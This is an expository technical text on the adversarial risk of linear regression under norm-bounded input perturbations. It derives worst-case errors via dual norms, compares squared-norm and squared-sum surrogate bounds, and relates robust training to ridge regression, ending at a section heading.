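# Adversarial risk of linear predictors under norm-bounded test-time perturbations, and the surrogates that make it tractable

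## How a bounded perturbation changes the error of a linear predictor

A linear predictor multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the products. In regression the sum is the prediction, and in classification only its sign matters. Statisticians usually judge a predictor by its average error on new inputs from the same population as the training data. Research on adversarial robustness instead assumes that, after training, an attacker can shift each input slightly in whichever direction increases the error most. This shift is called a test-time perturbation, and the average error under the worst permitted shifts is the adversarial risk.

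Testing predictors on perturbed inputs became popular because of neural networks, whose answers can change completely after alterations that people often cannot see. Linear predictors have the same weakness, and they are simple enough for its effect to be calculated exactly. With squared loss, the worst error at a single input has a simple formula for any norm used to bound the perturbation. The average of that error over a population is harder to work with because of a single term.

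### The order of events

Let x be a vector of d features and y a numeric label. A linear predictor with weights w outputs wᵀx. The residual is y − wᵀx, and the squared loss is its square.

Training fixes w before a fresh pair (x, y) is drawn from the population. The attacker, who knows w, x and y, then replaces x with x + δ, where δ is any vector with ‖δ‖ ≤ r. The predictor outputs wᵀ(x + δ), and the loss compares that output with the original y. The attacker can therefore tailor δ to each input but cannot influence training.

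The attack norm ‖·‖ determines which shifts count as small, and the attack budget r caps their size. Most of the literature uses one of three norms. A Euclidean attack limits the ordinary length of δ to r. A sup-norm attack can move every feature by up to r at the same time. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute movements to r, so moving one feature further leaves less of the budget for the others.

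A value of r means little without the scale of the features. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, call an attack small if r becomes negligible relative to the average norm of an input as the number of features d grows. With independent features of variance 1, a typical input has Euclidean length of about √d, so r = √(d/log d) counts as small even though it grows without limit. If each feature has variance 1/d instead, a typical input has length about 1, and r must shrink towards zero to count as small.

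The standard risk is the expected loss on unperturbed inputs:

A² = E[(y − wᵀx)²].

A is thus the root-mean-square error of the predictor. The adversarial risk puts the attacker inside the expectation:

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of (y − wᵀ(x + δ))² ].

Both are population quantities, so we can't observe them directly. Their empirical versions replace the expectation with an average over n samples. Adversarial training means choosing the w that minimises the empirical adversarial risk over the training sample.

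Much of the theory adds a model of where the labels come from: y = w0ᵀx + noise. Here w0 is the vector of generating weights, the features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x. Under this model

A² = (w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0) + σ²,

and no choice of w brings the standard risk below σ². The generating weights reach that floor. Whether they also do well against an attacker is a separate matter.

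### Dual norms

The attacker can change the prediction only through the number δᵀw, since wᵀ(x + δ) = wᵀx + δᵀw. The largest value of δᵀw over all perturbations of size at most 1 is the dual norm of w:

‖w‖∗ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of δᵀw.

A budget of r multiplies this by r, so the attacker can move the prediction by at most B = r‖w‖∗ in either direction. A and B are both in the units of the label, so they can be compared.

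The dual norm depends on which norm bounds the attack. Under a Euclidean bound, the best attack moves the input along w, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. Under a sup-norm bound, the attacker moves every feature by the full budget, each with the sign of its weight, so the contributions add up to the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm. Under an ℓ1 bound, the attacker does best to put the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that weight's absolute value.

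In general, the dual of the ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute entries, is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. When p lies strictly between 1 and infinity, the worst-case perturbation has entries proportional to sign(wᵢ)|wᵢ|^(q−1). At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the perturbation is parallel to w. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and the entries become closer in size. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without bound and nearly the whole budget goes to the feature with the largest absolute weight.

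An attacker can usually change some features more easily than others, and a weighted Euclidean norm accounts for this. If perturbations are measured by √(δᵀMδ) for a positive-definite matrix M, the dual norm is √(wᵀM⁻¹w). A large weight on a feature that is hard to change then adds little to B.

### The worst error at one point

For a fixed input x with label y, let e = y − wᵀx be the residual. A perturbation δ changes the squared error to (e − t)², where t = δᵀw. By the definition of the dual norm, t lies between −B and B, and it can take any value in that interval because the attacker can scale a perturbation down or reverse it. The problem over d-dimensional vectors δ therefore reduces to a problem over the single number t.

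The function (e − t)² is a parabola in t with its lowest point at t = e. On an interval centred at zero, a parabola of this kind is largest at the endpoint farther from e. If e is positive, that endpoint is −B; if e is negative, it is B. In both cases the distance from e is |e| + B, and the worst squared error at the point is

(|y − wᵀx| + r‖w‖∗)².

The perturbation δ = −r·sign(e)·v attains this bound, where v is a vector of size 1 in the attack norm with vᵀw = ‖w‖∗. It lowers a prediction that was already too low and raises one that was already too high. If e = 0, sign(e) can be taken as either +1 or −1.

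This elementary result appears in several papers. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) use the Euclidean case, where v is w divided by its length, in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. Ribeiro and Schön (2022) prove it for all ℓp attacks in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, by essentially the argument above. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) prove it for arbitrary norms in *Robust Linear Regression*, which is mainly about gradient descent. The paper by Dohmatob and Scetbon with the same main title is a different one, mainly about the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) expresses the worst perturbation for any norm through a subgradient of the dual norm at w, which is another description of v.

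This example shows how much the norm matters. Let w = (3, −4), x = (1, 1), y = 1 and r = 0.1. The clean prediction is 3 − 4 = −1, so the residual is 2 and the squared error is 4. The prediction is already too low, so the attacker increases the error by lowering it further.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Worst δ | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | – | (0, 0) | −1 | 4 |
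| Euclidean | 5 | (−0.06, 0.08) | −1.5 | 6.25 |
| sup-norm | 7 | (−0.1, 0.1) | −1.7 | 7.29 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, 0.1) | −1.4 | 5.76 |

When r is equal, the ranking holds whatever the other numbers are, because every perturbation within the ℓ1 budget is also within the Euclidean budget, and every perturbation within the Euclidean budget is also within the sup-norm budget. An attacker with more perturbations to choose from can do at least as much damage.

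Ribeiro and Schön's recipe for the ℓ1 attack is wrong because it selects the largest entry of w without accounting for absolute values or signs. For w = (3, −4), it would select the 3, and moving that feature by 0.1 yields a squared error of at most 2.3² = 5.29. The attack should instead move the feature with weight −4. Their formula for the risk is still correct, because it requires only that some perturbation attains the dual norm.

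The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on neural networks, uses the same recipe as the optimal sup-norm attack on a linear predictor. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the input, then moves every feature by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. For a linear predictor the approximation is exact, so the attack is optimal.

Expanding the square gives e² + 2B|e| + B². The attack therefore adds 2B|e| + B² to the loss at the point, an increase that grows with the size of the original error. In the Euclidean example, where B is 0.5, the loss rises by 2.25 at a point with residual 2 and by 0.25 at a point that the same weights fit perfectly.

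### The average, and the term that resists a formula

Because B is the same for every input, averaging the expanded square is easy up to a point:

adversarial risk = A² + 2B·E|residual| + B².

The first term is the standard risk, and the last depends only on the weights and the perturbation budget. The middle term, the cross term, contains the mean absolute residual. This is not in general a function of A, because the covariance of features and label determines the second moment of every residual but not its mean absolute value.

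When A = B = 1, three residual distributions with mean zero and variance 1 give different adversarial risks. If the residual is always +1 or −1, its mean absolute value is 1 and the adversarial risk is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the residual is Gaussian, its mean absolute value is about 0.80 and the risk is about 3.60. If the residual is 0 with probability 0.99 and +10 or −10 with probability 0.005 each, its mean absolute value is 0.1 and the risk is 2.2. The standard risk, the budget and the weights therefore do not determine the adversarial risk on their own.

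This is because an attacker who pushes the residual e at each point further in its own direction raises the squared error there by 2B|e| + B². The 2B|e| term contributes at every input when errors are spread evenly, but when a few huge errors make up the whole variance, the increase at most inputs is only B².

If the attacker must instead choose one δ in advance and apply it to every input, the expected loss is A² − 2t·E[residual] + t², with t = δᵀw as before. When the residuals average zero, the middle term vanishes and the attacker can raise the expected loss to at most A² + B². The cross term in the risk under per-input perturbations is therefore exactly what the attacker gains from seeing each pair (x, y) before choosing δ, because the pair reveals the sign of the error.

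The adversarial risk of a given predictor is easy to estimate. Analysts routinely report the root-mean-square error and the mean absolute error on a test sample, and the weights and the budget determine B. These three numbers give the adversarial risk on that sample without any search for perturbations. Finding the best predictor is harder because w varies. Under the linear model, the residual is (w0 − w)ᵀx plus noise, and changing w can change the shape of its distribution as well as its spread. E|residual| therefore depends on w in a way that involves the whole distribution of the features. The two surrogates that theorists use in place of the risk, A² + B² and (A + B)², do not contain E|residual|.

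### What Gaussian data make explicit

With Gaussian features and independent Gaussian noise, this complication disappears. Every weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the residual stays Gaussian whatever w is, and only its spread A changes. A Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation A has mean absolute value √(2/π)·A, where √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Hence

adversarial risk = A² + 2√(2/π)·A·B + B².

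Javanmard and colleagues derived the formula for Euclidean attacks on isotropic features, where Σ is the identity matrix. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) extended it to any positive-definite Σ, still for Euclidean attacks. Scetbon and Dohmatob extended it to every attack norm, and Dohmatob and Scetbon restated it with label noise.

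The papers measure the error against different labels. Xing and colleagues, like Scetbon and Dohmatob, use the noiseless label w0ᵀx, so their A is √((w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0)), without a σ² term. The other two papers use the noisy y. This choice changes the standard risk only by a constant, which can be ignored, but it changes the adversarial risk by more because the noise also enters the cross term. For example, if w = w0 and B = 0.5, the adversarial risk against noiseless labels is 0.25. With noise of variance 1, it is 1 + 0.80 + 0.25, about 2.05, and subtracting the noise variance still leaves 1.05. The cross term vanishes at w0 only if the labels are noiseless. Dohmatob and Scetbon omit it in one example, where they give the risk of w0 as σ² + B², but this doesn't affect their theorems, which hold only up to constant factors.

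When the data are Gaussian, the adversarial risk in linear regression has a closed form at any given w, but there is usually no closed form for the w that minimises it.

Xing and colleagues show how far one can get with a Euclidean attack and noiseless labels. Write c for √(2/π). Setting the gradient of the risk to zero and collecting terms gives

Σ(w − w0) + λw = 0, with λ = r²·(1 + cA/B) / (1 + cB/A).

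Given λ, w is the solution of a linear system, but λ itself depends on w through A and B, so one generally has to find it numerically. (When the budget is small or large enough, there is no stationary point, and the minimum is at w0 or at zero, respectively.) For isotropic features the equation has an explicit solution, a rescaled copy of w0. For general Σ it is hard to solve explicitly, and an attack norm other than the Euclidean one replaces λw with a less convenient term. This is why Dohmatob and Scetbon write that the exact expression "does not lend itself well to analysis".

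### The risk is convex

Whether an implicit minimiser is hard to compute depends on whether the objective is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Every local minimum of a convex objective is global. Scetbon and Dohmatob describe the adversarial risk as complicated to optimise "due to its non-convexity", but Xing and colleagues prove that it is convex.

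The adversarial risk is convex in w, as Xing and colleagues state, and this holds well beyond their setting. For fixed x, y and δ, the loss (y − wᵀ(x + δ))² is the square of an affine function of w, so it is convex in w. The maximum of these losses over δ is also convex, and so is the expectation of that maximum, because it is a weighted average of convex functions. The argument works for any attack norm and any data distribution with a finite second moment, and it also covers the empirical risk. For Euclidean attacks on Gaussian features, Xing and colleagues also show that the convexity is strict. The matrix of second derivatives is positive definite everywhere except at w = 0 and w = w0, where one of the two norms has a kink and the derivatives do not exist.

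The mistaken remark is understandable, because the cross term in the Gaussian formula without noise is a constant times the product of a norm of w − w0 and a norm of w, which is not convex on its own. For example, with a single feature of variance 1 and w0 = 1, the product is |w − 1|·|w|. It is zero at w = 0 and w = 1 but 1/4 halfway between them, whereas a convex function that is zero at two points cannot be positive between them. In the full risk, the squared terms outweigh this nonconvexity. Between 0 and 1, the second derivative of the risk is 2(1 − 2√(2/π)·r + r²), which is positive for every r because √(2/π) is less than 1. With r = 1, the risk is 1 at both ends and about 0.90 in the middle.

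For other residual distributions, a different constant replaces √(2/π), but it never exceeds 1 because a mean absolute value cannot exceed the root mean square. The cross term is never large enough to break the convexity.

One can therefore solve adversarial training for linear regression directly, by minimising the average of (|yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ| + r‖w‖∗)² over the training sample. Ribeiro and Schön do this with standard convex-optimisation methods, with no inner loop that searches for attacks. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) works from the same expression. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, generalised it to an attacker who may perturb some samples more than others, subject to an overall limit; the uniform cap of r per sample is an extreme case. Because the exact problem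 is already convex, the case for a surrogate has to rest on what it makes easier to see, such as how the best weights depend on r, Σ and w0.

### The label stays where it was

Everything so far assumes that the attacker changes the input but not the label. Dohmatob and Scetbon state this assumption explicitly. Stefansson and colleagues build it into their measure of distance between samples, which is infinite when the labels differ.

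Assuming that the label y stays fixed when the input is perturbed seems natural for classification, because a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. The assumption is less clear-cut for regression under a linear model. If the label really equals w0ᵀx plus noise, then changing the actual input from x to x + δ would also change the label, by w0ᵀδ. Holding y fixed therefore describes a change to the record of the input, not to the quantity recorded. For example, altering a laboratory value in a patient's file changes the blood pressure that a model predicts from the file, but not the patient's actual blood pressure. A drug that changed the actual laboratory value might also change the patient's blood pressure, and the fixed-label risk would be the wrong measure for that case.

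The choice decides whether there is anything to study. Suppose that the label did move with the input, to w0ᵀ(x + δ) plus the same noise. The error after the attack would be the old residual plus δᵀ(w0 − w), and the derivation for a single point would go through with w − w0 in place of w:

(|y − wᵀx| + r‖w − w0‖∗)².

At w = w0 the second part is zero for every budget and every attack norm, so the risk is σ², the lowest standard risk that any weights can achieve. The generating weights would therefore always be optimal, and robustness would never reduce accuracy. When the label is fixed, the penalty depends on ‖w‖∗ instead, so even a predictor that has learned the true relationship perfectly is penalized for large weights.

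## Two surrogates and how closely they bound the risk

A and B settle everything in the adversarial risk except the mean absolute residual. Divide that by A and call the ratio m:

m = E|residual| / A.

This ratio lies between 0 and 1, and for Gaussian residuals it is about 0.80. In this notation

adversarial risk = A² + 2mAB + B².

Since m generally changes with w, each surrogate fixes it at one of its extreme values, 0 or 1. Setting m = 0 gives the squared-norm surrogate, A² + B², which is the standard risk plus the square of the scaled dual norm of the weights. Setting m = 1 gives the squared-sum surrogate, (A + B)².

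### One inequality gives both bounds

Multiplying out shows that the adversarial risk is a weighted average of the two surrogates:

risk = (1 − m)(A² + B²) + m(A + B)².

The risk is a weighted average of the two surrogates, so the squared-norm surrogate is a lower bound and the squared-sum surrogate an upper bound for any attack norm and any data distribution with finite second moments. For Gaussian residuals, the weights are about 0.20 on the squared-norm surrogate and 0.80 on the squared-sum surrogate, so the risk is much closer to the upper bound.

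How far each surrogate can be from the risk depends on how far they can be from each other. Because (A − B)² ≥ 0, we have 2AB ≤ A² + B², and hence (A + B)² ≤ 2(A² + B²), with equality exactly when A = B. Using this inequality to eliminate first one surrogate and then the other from the weighted average gives

risk ≤ (1 − m)(A² + B²) + 2m(A² + B²) = (1 + m)(A² + B²),

risk ≥ ½(1 − m)(A + B)² + m(A + B)² = ½(1 + m)(A + B)².

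Together with the ordering above, this proves two sandwiches:

A² + B² ≤ risk ≤ (1 + m)(A² + B²),

risk ≤ (A + B)² ≤ (2/(1 + m)) · risk.

The constants depend only on m, not on the number of features, the covariance matrix, the budget or the attack norm. Since m is at most 1, the squared-norm surrogate underestimates the risk by at most a factor of 2, which is the bound that Ribeiro and Schön prove for any distribution. Since m is at least 0, the squared-sum surrogate overestimates the risk by at most a factor of 2. With m = √(2/π), the factors are about 1.80 and 1.1124. Scetbon and Dohmatob found the second factor by writing the ratio of risk to surrogate as a function of B/A and locating its minimum at B/A = 1.

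The three residual distributions from the previous section, all with A = B = 1, cover the range:

| Residual | m | Risk | Risk ÷ (A² + B²) | (A + B)² ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always +1 or −1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 3.60 | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| 0 in 99% of cases, otherwise ±10 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.82 |

The squared-sum surrogate has the smaller factor whenever m exceeds √2 − 1, about 0.41. Most textbook error distributions have an m well above that. A uniform residual has m ≈ 0.87. A Laplace residual, whose tails are heavier than Gaussian ones, has m ≈ 0.71, and the squared-sum surrogate is still within a factor of 1.18. The order reverses only when there are rare and very large errors.

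These factors are all worst cases that occur only when A = B. If either A or B is a tenth of the other, the Gaussian factors shrink to 1.16 and 1.03. When either is negligible, so is their product, and both surrogates are almost exact.

### From a close value to good weights

Closeness in value would be of little use if the weights that minimise a surrogate could have a terrible adversarial risk. They can't. Write R(w) for the adversarial risk, N(w) for the squared-norm surrogate and S(w) for the squared-sum surrogate. Let w° minimise R. If ŵ minimises N, then

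R(ŵ) ≤ (1 + m)N(ŵ) ≤ (1 + m)N(w°) ≤ (1 + m)R(w°).

If instead ŵ minimises S, then

R(ŵ) ≤ S(ŵ) ≤ S(w°) ≤ (2/(1 + m)) · R(w°).

In each line, the middle step holds because ŵ minimises the surrogate, and the outer steps follow from the sandwich bounds. So the factor that bounds the surrogate's error in approximating the risk also bounds how far the risk of ŵ is from the minimum. Scetbon and Dohmatob describe their factor of 1.1124 as roughly 90% optimality.

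The m in the two lines belongs to different weights. For the squared-norm surrogate, it is the m of ŵ, which one can estimate from the residuals of the fitted predictor. For the squared-sum surrogate, it is the m of w°, and someone using a surrogate has not computed w°. With Gaussian data the two values are equal, because m is the same for every w. The argument does not require w to range over all vectors, so it also holds when comparing only predictors whose standard risk stays below some limit.

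An example with a single feature shows that the factor of 1.1124 cannot be improved. Suppose the data are Gaussian with variance 1, the generating weight is 1, there is no label noise, and the budget r is just above 1. The squared-sum surrogate is (|1 − w| + r|w|)², which has its minimum at w = 0, where the risk is 1. The lowest achievable risk is about 0.90, near w = 1/2, so the ratio is about 1.11 and the factor is essentially attained.

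The squared-norm surrogate does better in this example than its constant suggests. At r = 1, it and the risk are both minimised at w = 1/2, although its value there, 0.5, is too low by the full factor of 1.80. Where A = B, a small change in w changes A² + B² by 2A times the change in A + B, so a point that minimises one surrogate also minimises the other. With Gaussian data the risk is a fixed weighted average of the two surrogates, so the same point minimises it as well. The squared-norm surrogate's value is therefore furthest from the risk where its minimiser is exactly right, and for Gaussian data the risk at its minimiser is always less than 1.80 times the minimum risk.

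### An explicit penalty

Under the linear model, minimising the squared-norm surrogate means minimising

(w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0) + r²‖w‖∗².

The noise variance has dropped out because it is a constant. This leaves the familiar type of problem in which we keep w close to the generating weights, measuring distance by the effect on predictions, while penalizing the size of w. The penalty coefficient, usually written λ, is r², so it requires no tuning or preliminary calculation.

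This rule is a main result of *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2024), the published version of their 2023 preprint. They prove that the weights with λ = r² attain the optimal adversarial risk up to an absolute constant, for every attack norm and every covariance matrix. They derive this as a special case of a theorem about predictors with limited standard risk. The chain of inequalities for N above proves it directly, with the constant 1.80.

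Xing and colleagues derived the exact condition for Euclidean attacks, λ = r²(1 + cA/B)/(1 + cB/A) with c = √(2/π). The squared-norm surrogate sets c to 0, which gives the explicit rule λ = r². The squared-sum surrogate sets c to 1, which gives λ = r²A/B, and this is not an explicit rule because A/B still depends on w.

The exact λ equals r² when A = B but can be far from it otherwise. If r = 0.1, the weights have length 1 and the root-mean-square error is 1, most of it from label noise, then A/B is 10 and the exact λ is about 0.083, roughly eight times r². So r² can be a poor estimate of the best penalty. The theorem concerns the adversarial risk of the resulting weights, which can change little even when λ changes a lot.

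For weighted Euclidean norms, also known as Mahalanobis norms, the solution has a closed form. If √(δᵀMδ) measures the attack, then ‖w‖∗² = wᵀM⁻¹w. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives Σ(w − w0) + r²M⁻¹w = 0, and therefore

w = (Σ + r²M⁻¹)⁻¹Σw0.

With M equal to the identity matrix the attack is Euclidean and this is ridge regression, which penalises the squared Euclidean norm of the weights, applied to the whole population. Substituting the solution back into the surrogate gives its lowest value,

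σ² + w0ᵀ(Σ⁻¹ + M/r²)⁻¹w0.

For Gaussian data, the best possible adversarial risk is between 1 and 1.80 times this number. The number is given by a formula in Σ, M, r, w0 and σ alone, and the exact theory has no such formula.

Suppose two independent features have variance 1 and generating weights (1, 1), there is no noise, r = 1, and the second feature is three times as hard for the attacker to move as the first. M is then diagonal with entries 1 and 9, so the rule multiplies the first weight by 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the second by 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9. An ordinary ridge penalty would have halved both weights, even though the second feature is harder to move.

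Other attack norms have no such general formula, but the coefficient r² stays the same. Only the norm that it multiplies changes.

### A sum of two norms

Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so the weights that minimise (A + B)² are those that minimise A + B. Without label noise that objective is

√((w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0)) + r‖w‖∗,

a norm of w − w0 plus a norm of w. With noise, A is the Euclidean length of the vector Σ^(1/2)(w − w0) extended by one further entry, σ, so the objective remains a sum of two norms and remains convex. For sup-norm, Euclidean and ℓ1 attacks, standard convex solvers accept it as it stands.

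For the noiseless objective Scetbon and Dohmatob give a simple iterative method, which rests on rewriting the first norm. The Euclidean length of a vector is the largest inner product that it has with any vector z of length at most 1. The minimisation over w thus becomes a search for a saddle point, where w makes an expression small and z makes it large. Each round takes three steps:

1. Move z in the direction of Σ^(1/2)(w − w0), and shorten it to length 1 if it has become longer.
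2. Move w against Σ^(1/2)z, then shrink it by a step that depends on the dual norm. For sup-norm attacks this step subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight and sets the small ones to zero.
3. Extrapolate slightly from the old w to the new one, and use the extrapolated point in the next round.

The error of the averaged iterates falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The method suits any attack whose dual norm has a shrinking step that is easy to compute. In practice w0 and Σ are unknown, so one must estimate them first. Alternatively, one can replace A with the root-mean-square residual on a sample, which gives the square-root lasso for sup-norm attacks.

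The squared-sum surrogate is also the highest adversarial risk possible when only the means and covariances of the features and the label are known. For any given w, some distribution with those moments makes every residual +A or −A, which gives an adversarial risk of exactly (A + B)², and no distribution with the same moments gives a higher risk. Minimising the surrogate therefore protects against the least favourable error distribution with those moments as well as against the attacker.

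### Where the label noise belongs

Let a² = (w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0) be the part of A² that is not label noise, so that A² = a² + σ². The squared-norm surrogate is a² + σ² + B² however its terms are grouped, but the squared-sum surrogate depends on whether the noise is inside the square. The version used so far, (A + B)², has it inside, while Dohmatob and Scetbon place it outside and use σ² + (a + B)².

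The papers also order the risk and the surrogate differently. Scetbon and Dohmatob, who measure errors against noiseless labels, correctly put the risk below the surrogate. The later paper attributes its bound to their paper but puts the surrogate below the risk, and Dohmatob and Scetbon's preprint has the same line. However, the lemma in the later paper's appendix proves that the risk is below the surrogate, for an expression without noise.

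With Gaussian data, subtraction shows what is true:

risk − [σ² + (a + B)²] = 2B(c√(a² + σ²) − a).

For B > 0, the right-hand side is positive when σ² > (π/2 − 1)a², or σ greater than about 0.76a, and negative when σ is smaller. At w = w0, where a = 0, the risk is above the surrogate whenever there is label noise. When there is no noise and a > 0, the risk is below the surrogate.

A two-sided bound survives. Removing σ² from under the square root can only lower the risk, so

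risk ≥ σ² + a² + 2caB + B² ≥ σ² + ½(1 + c)(a + B)² ≥ ½(1 + c)[σ² + (a + B)²].

In the other direction, the squared-norm bound gives

risk ≤ (1 + c)(σ² + a² + B²) ≤ (1 + c)[σ² + (a + B)²].

The surrogate with the noise outside is thus at most 1.11 times the risk, and the risk is at most 1.80 times the surrogate. The second constant cannot be lowered, because the two sides are equal at w = w0 when B = σ. Dohmatob and Scetbon's theorems depend only on orders of magnitude, so the slip does not affect them.

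Whether the noise is inside or outside the surrogate matters when minimising it. With the noise outside, both constants enter the chain of inequalities, and the guarantee weakens from a factor of 1.11 to 1.80 × 1.11 = 2. Suppose there is a single feature with variance 1, generating weight 1, σ = 1 and r = 0.99. The surrogate with the noise outside has its minimum at w = 1, where the adversarial risk is about 3.56. Minimising A + B with the noise inside gives w = 0, the best choice, where the risk is 2.

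The noise term does belong outside the square if the attacker doesn't know the label. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who knows the label from one who must act before it is available, and adopts the latter as the more sensible assumption. In the linear model, this second attacker sees x but not y, and so can only push the prediction away from w0ᵀx. The noise is independent of that push and has mean zero, so it adds exactly σ² to the expected squared loss. For Gaussian features, the risk is then σ² + a² + 2caB + B², and σ² + (a + B)² is an upper bound that is at most 1.11 times the risk at every noise level. At the generating weights, this attacker raises the risk from σ² to σ² + B², the figure that Dohmatob and Scetbon give in their example. However, their formal definition lets the perturbation depend on both x and y.

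### Whether a convex risk needs a surrogate

The adversarial risk is convex, so it can be minimised directly, without a surrogate. This is usually the better choice for a single data set and a single attack, because exact adversarial training loses no constant factor.

Speed is a weak reply to this. General-purpose solvers can be slow on large problems, as Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, acknowledge, but they answer with specialised algorithms for the exact problem. For regression these repeatedly solve ridge problems. An identity shows how ridge regression can come in. For a residual e and a number η between 0 and 1, the smallest value of

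e²/η + B²/(1 − η)

over η is (|e| + B)². If every sample has its own η, and these numbers stay fixed for a moment, the exact training objective becomes weighted least squares plus a penalty on the squared dual norm. One can then update the η and repeat. Setting every η to 1/2 gives twice the squared-norm surrogate, so the surrogate amounts to a single round of such a scheme from an even start.

The better arguments for using a surrogate concern what one can learn from the solution. A solver returns weights for one budget and one data set, whereas the rule λ = r² describes how near-optimal weights change with the budget, the features attacked and the covariance matrix, even before anyone has collected data.

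A second reason is that both surrogates need only means and covariances, whereas the closed form for the exact risk holds only if the residuals are Gaussian or at least keep the same shape as w varies. Without the Gaussian assumption, the guaranteed factor rises to 2.

Ribeiro and Schön make the third argument, that the bounds let researchers reuse existing statistical results. Exact formulas for the adversarial risk of trained predictors in high dimensions exist, but they are often solutions of polynomial or integral equations, which are hard to gain insight from. Researchers have already worked out the standard risk and the norm of the weights for many estimators, for reasons unrelated to attacks. The upper and lower bounds convert any such pair of results into a result about robustness. For example, if the standard risk stays bounded as one adds features, the adversarial risk grows without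 limit if and only if r‖w‖∗ does.

Similar reasoning applies beyond linear predictors. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* relates its adversarial risk to a training objective that is the ordinary prediction error plus a weighted measure of how much perturbations change the prediction. The risk and the objective agree up to a constant factor once the noise variance is subtracted. For a linear predictor with squared loss, the largest squared change in the prediction is B², so with equal weights the objective is the squared-norm surrogate.

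### What a constant factor leaves open

The guarantees multiply the whole adversarial risk, including the noise variance σ², which no predictor can avoid. If σ² is 1 and the best achievable adversarial risk is 1.05, a factor of 1.80 allows a risk of 1.89, so the excess over σ² could be 0.89 instead of 0.05. Such a bound is of little use when noise dominates. It is informative when the risk changes by orders of magnitude, for instance when it tends to zero for one sequence of predictors and not for another.

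Nor can it rank two predictors whose risks differ by less than the factor. The following three, with Gaussian residuals, could all come from the same population:

| Weights | A | B | A² + B² | Risk | (A + B)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| larger | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.76 | 1.96 |
| zero | 1.39 | 0 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

The small weights clearly have the lowest adversarial risk, and the zero weights have the highest. The squared-norm surrogate ranks the larger weights first because it omits the cross term and so understates the risk most where A and B are equal. The squared-sum surrogate correctly ranks the small weights first, but it overstates the risk most where A and B are equal, so it ranks the larger weights last, behind the zero weights, which ignore the input.

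Even when a surrogate ranks two predictors correctly, it can exaggerate the difference between them. In the example with two features, the squared-norm surrogate falls by almost half, from 1.11 at the generating weights to 0.60 at the weights (0.5, 0.9), while the adversarial risk falls only from 1.11 to 1.07. To compare two particular predictors, it is better to estimate the adversarial risk itself from test data.

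## Euclidean attacks, ridge regression and early stopping

When the features are Gaussian and the attack is Euclidean, the exact optimum has a form simple enough to compare with the minimisers of the two surrogates. It also connects robustness with ridge regression and early stopping. For now, we assume that the labels are noiseless, so that A² = (w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0), and let ‖·‖ be the Euclidean norm, so that B = r‖w‖.

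### The best weights are a ridge solution

Xing and colleagues prove that the weights with the lowest adversarial risk are always of the form

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw0,

with λ somewhere between zero and infinity. The squared-norm surrogate leads to a ridge solution too, but it fixes λ at r², whereas the exact λ solves the implicit equation given earlier, which involves A and B at the solution itself.

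The features are uncorrelated along the principal directions of Σ, so the penalty shrinks each component of w0 separately. In a direction with variance s, the ridge solution keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) of the component. With λ = 1, it keeps 99% of the component if the variance is 100, and 1% if the variance is 0.01. A weight vector of a given length is equally exposed to attack whatever its direction, but it explains much more of the label in directions where the features vary a lot.

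With c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 as before, two budgets mark the ends of the range in which the equation has a solution:

r₁ = c‖w0‖ / √(w0ᵀΣ⁻¹w0) and r₂ = ‖Σw0‖ / (c√(w0ᵀΣw0)).

For r up to r₁, the best weights are w0, with λ = 0, and from r₂ onwards they are zero. The threshold r₁ comes from comparing two effects of a small step h away from w0. The step raises the cross term by about 2cr‖w0‖√(hᵀΣh) and lowers B² by at most about 2r²√(w0ᵀΣ⁻¹w0)·√(hᵀΣh). Both effects are proportional to the size of the step, and the increase is at least as large as the decrease for every r up to r₁. Because the risk is convex, a point that no small step improves is the global minimum. The same comparison at w = 0 gives r₂.

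For two independent features with variances 4 and 1 and w0 = (1, 1), the thresholds are about 1.01 and 2.31. At r = 1.366, the implicit equation gives λ = 1, whereas r² is 1.87.

| Choice of weights | Weights | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| generating weights | (1, 1) | 3.73 |
| exact penalty, λ = 1 | (0.80, 0.50) | 3.39 |
| explicit penalty, λ = r² | (0.68, 0.35) | 3.44 |
| zero | (0, 0) | 5.00 |

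The explicit penalty is almost twice the exact one, yet it raises the risk by less than 2%.

Xing and colleagues also point out that the robust optimum need not be sparse even when w0 is. If only ten of 300 generating weights are nonzero and the features are correlated, multiplying w0 by (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σ generally makes all 300 weights nonzero. Defending against Euclidean attacks therefore gives no reason to use fewer features.

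### Isotropic features in full

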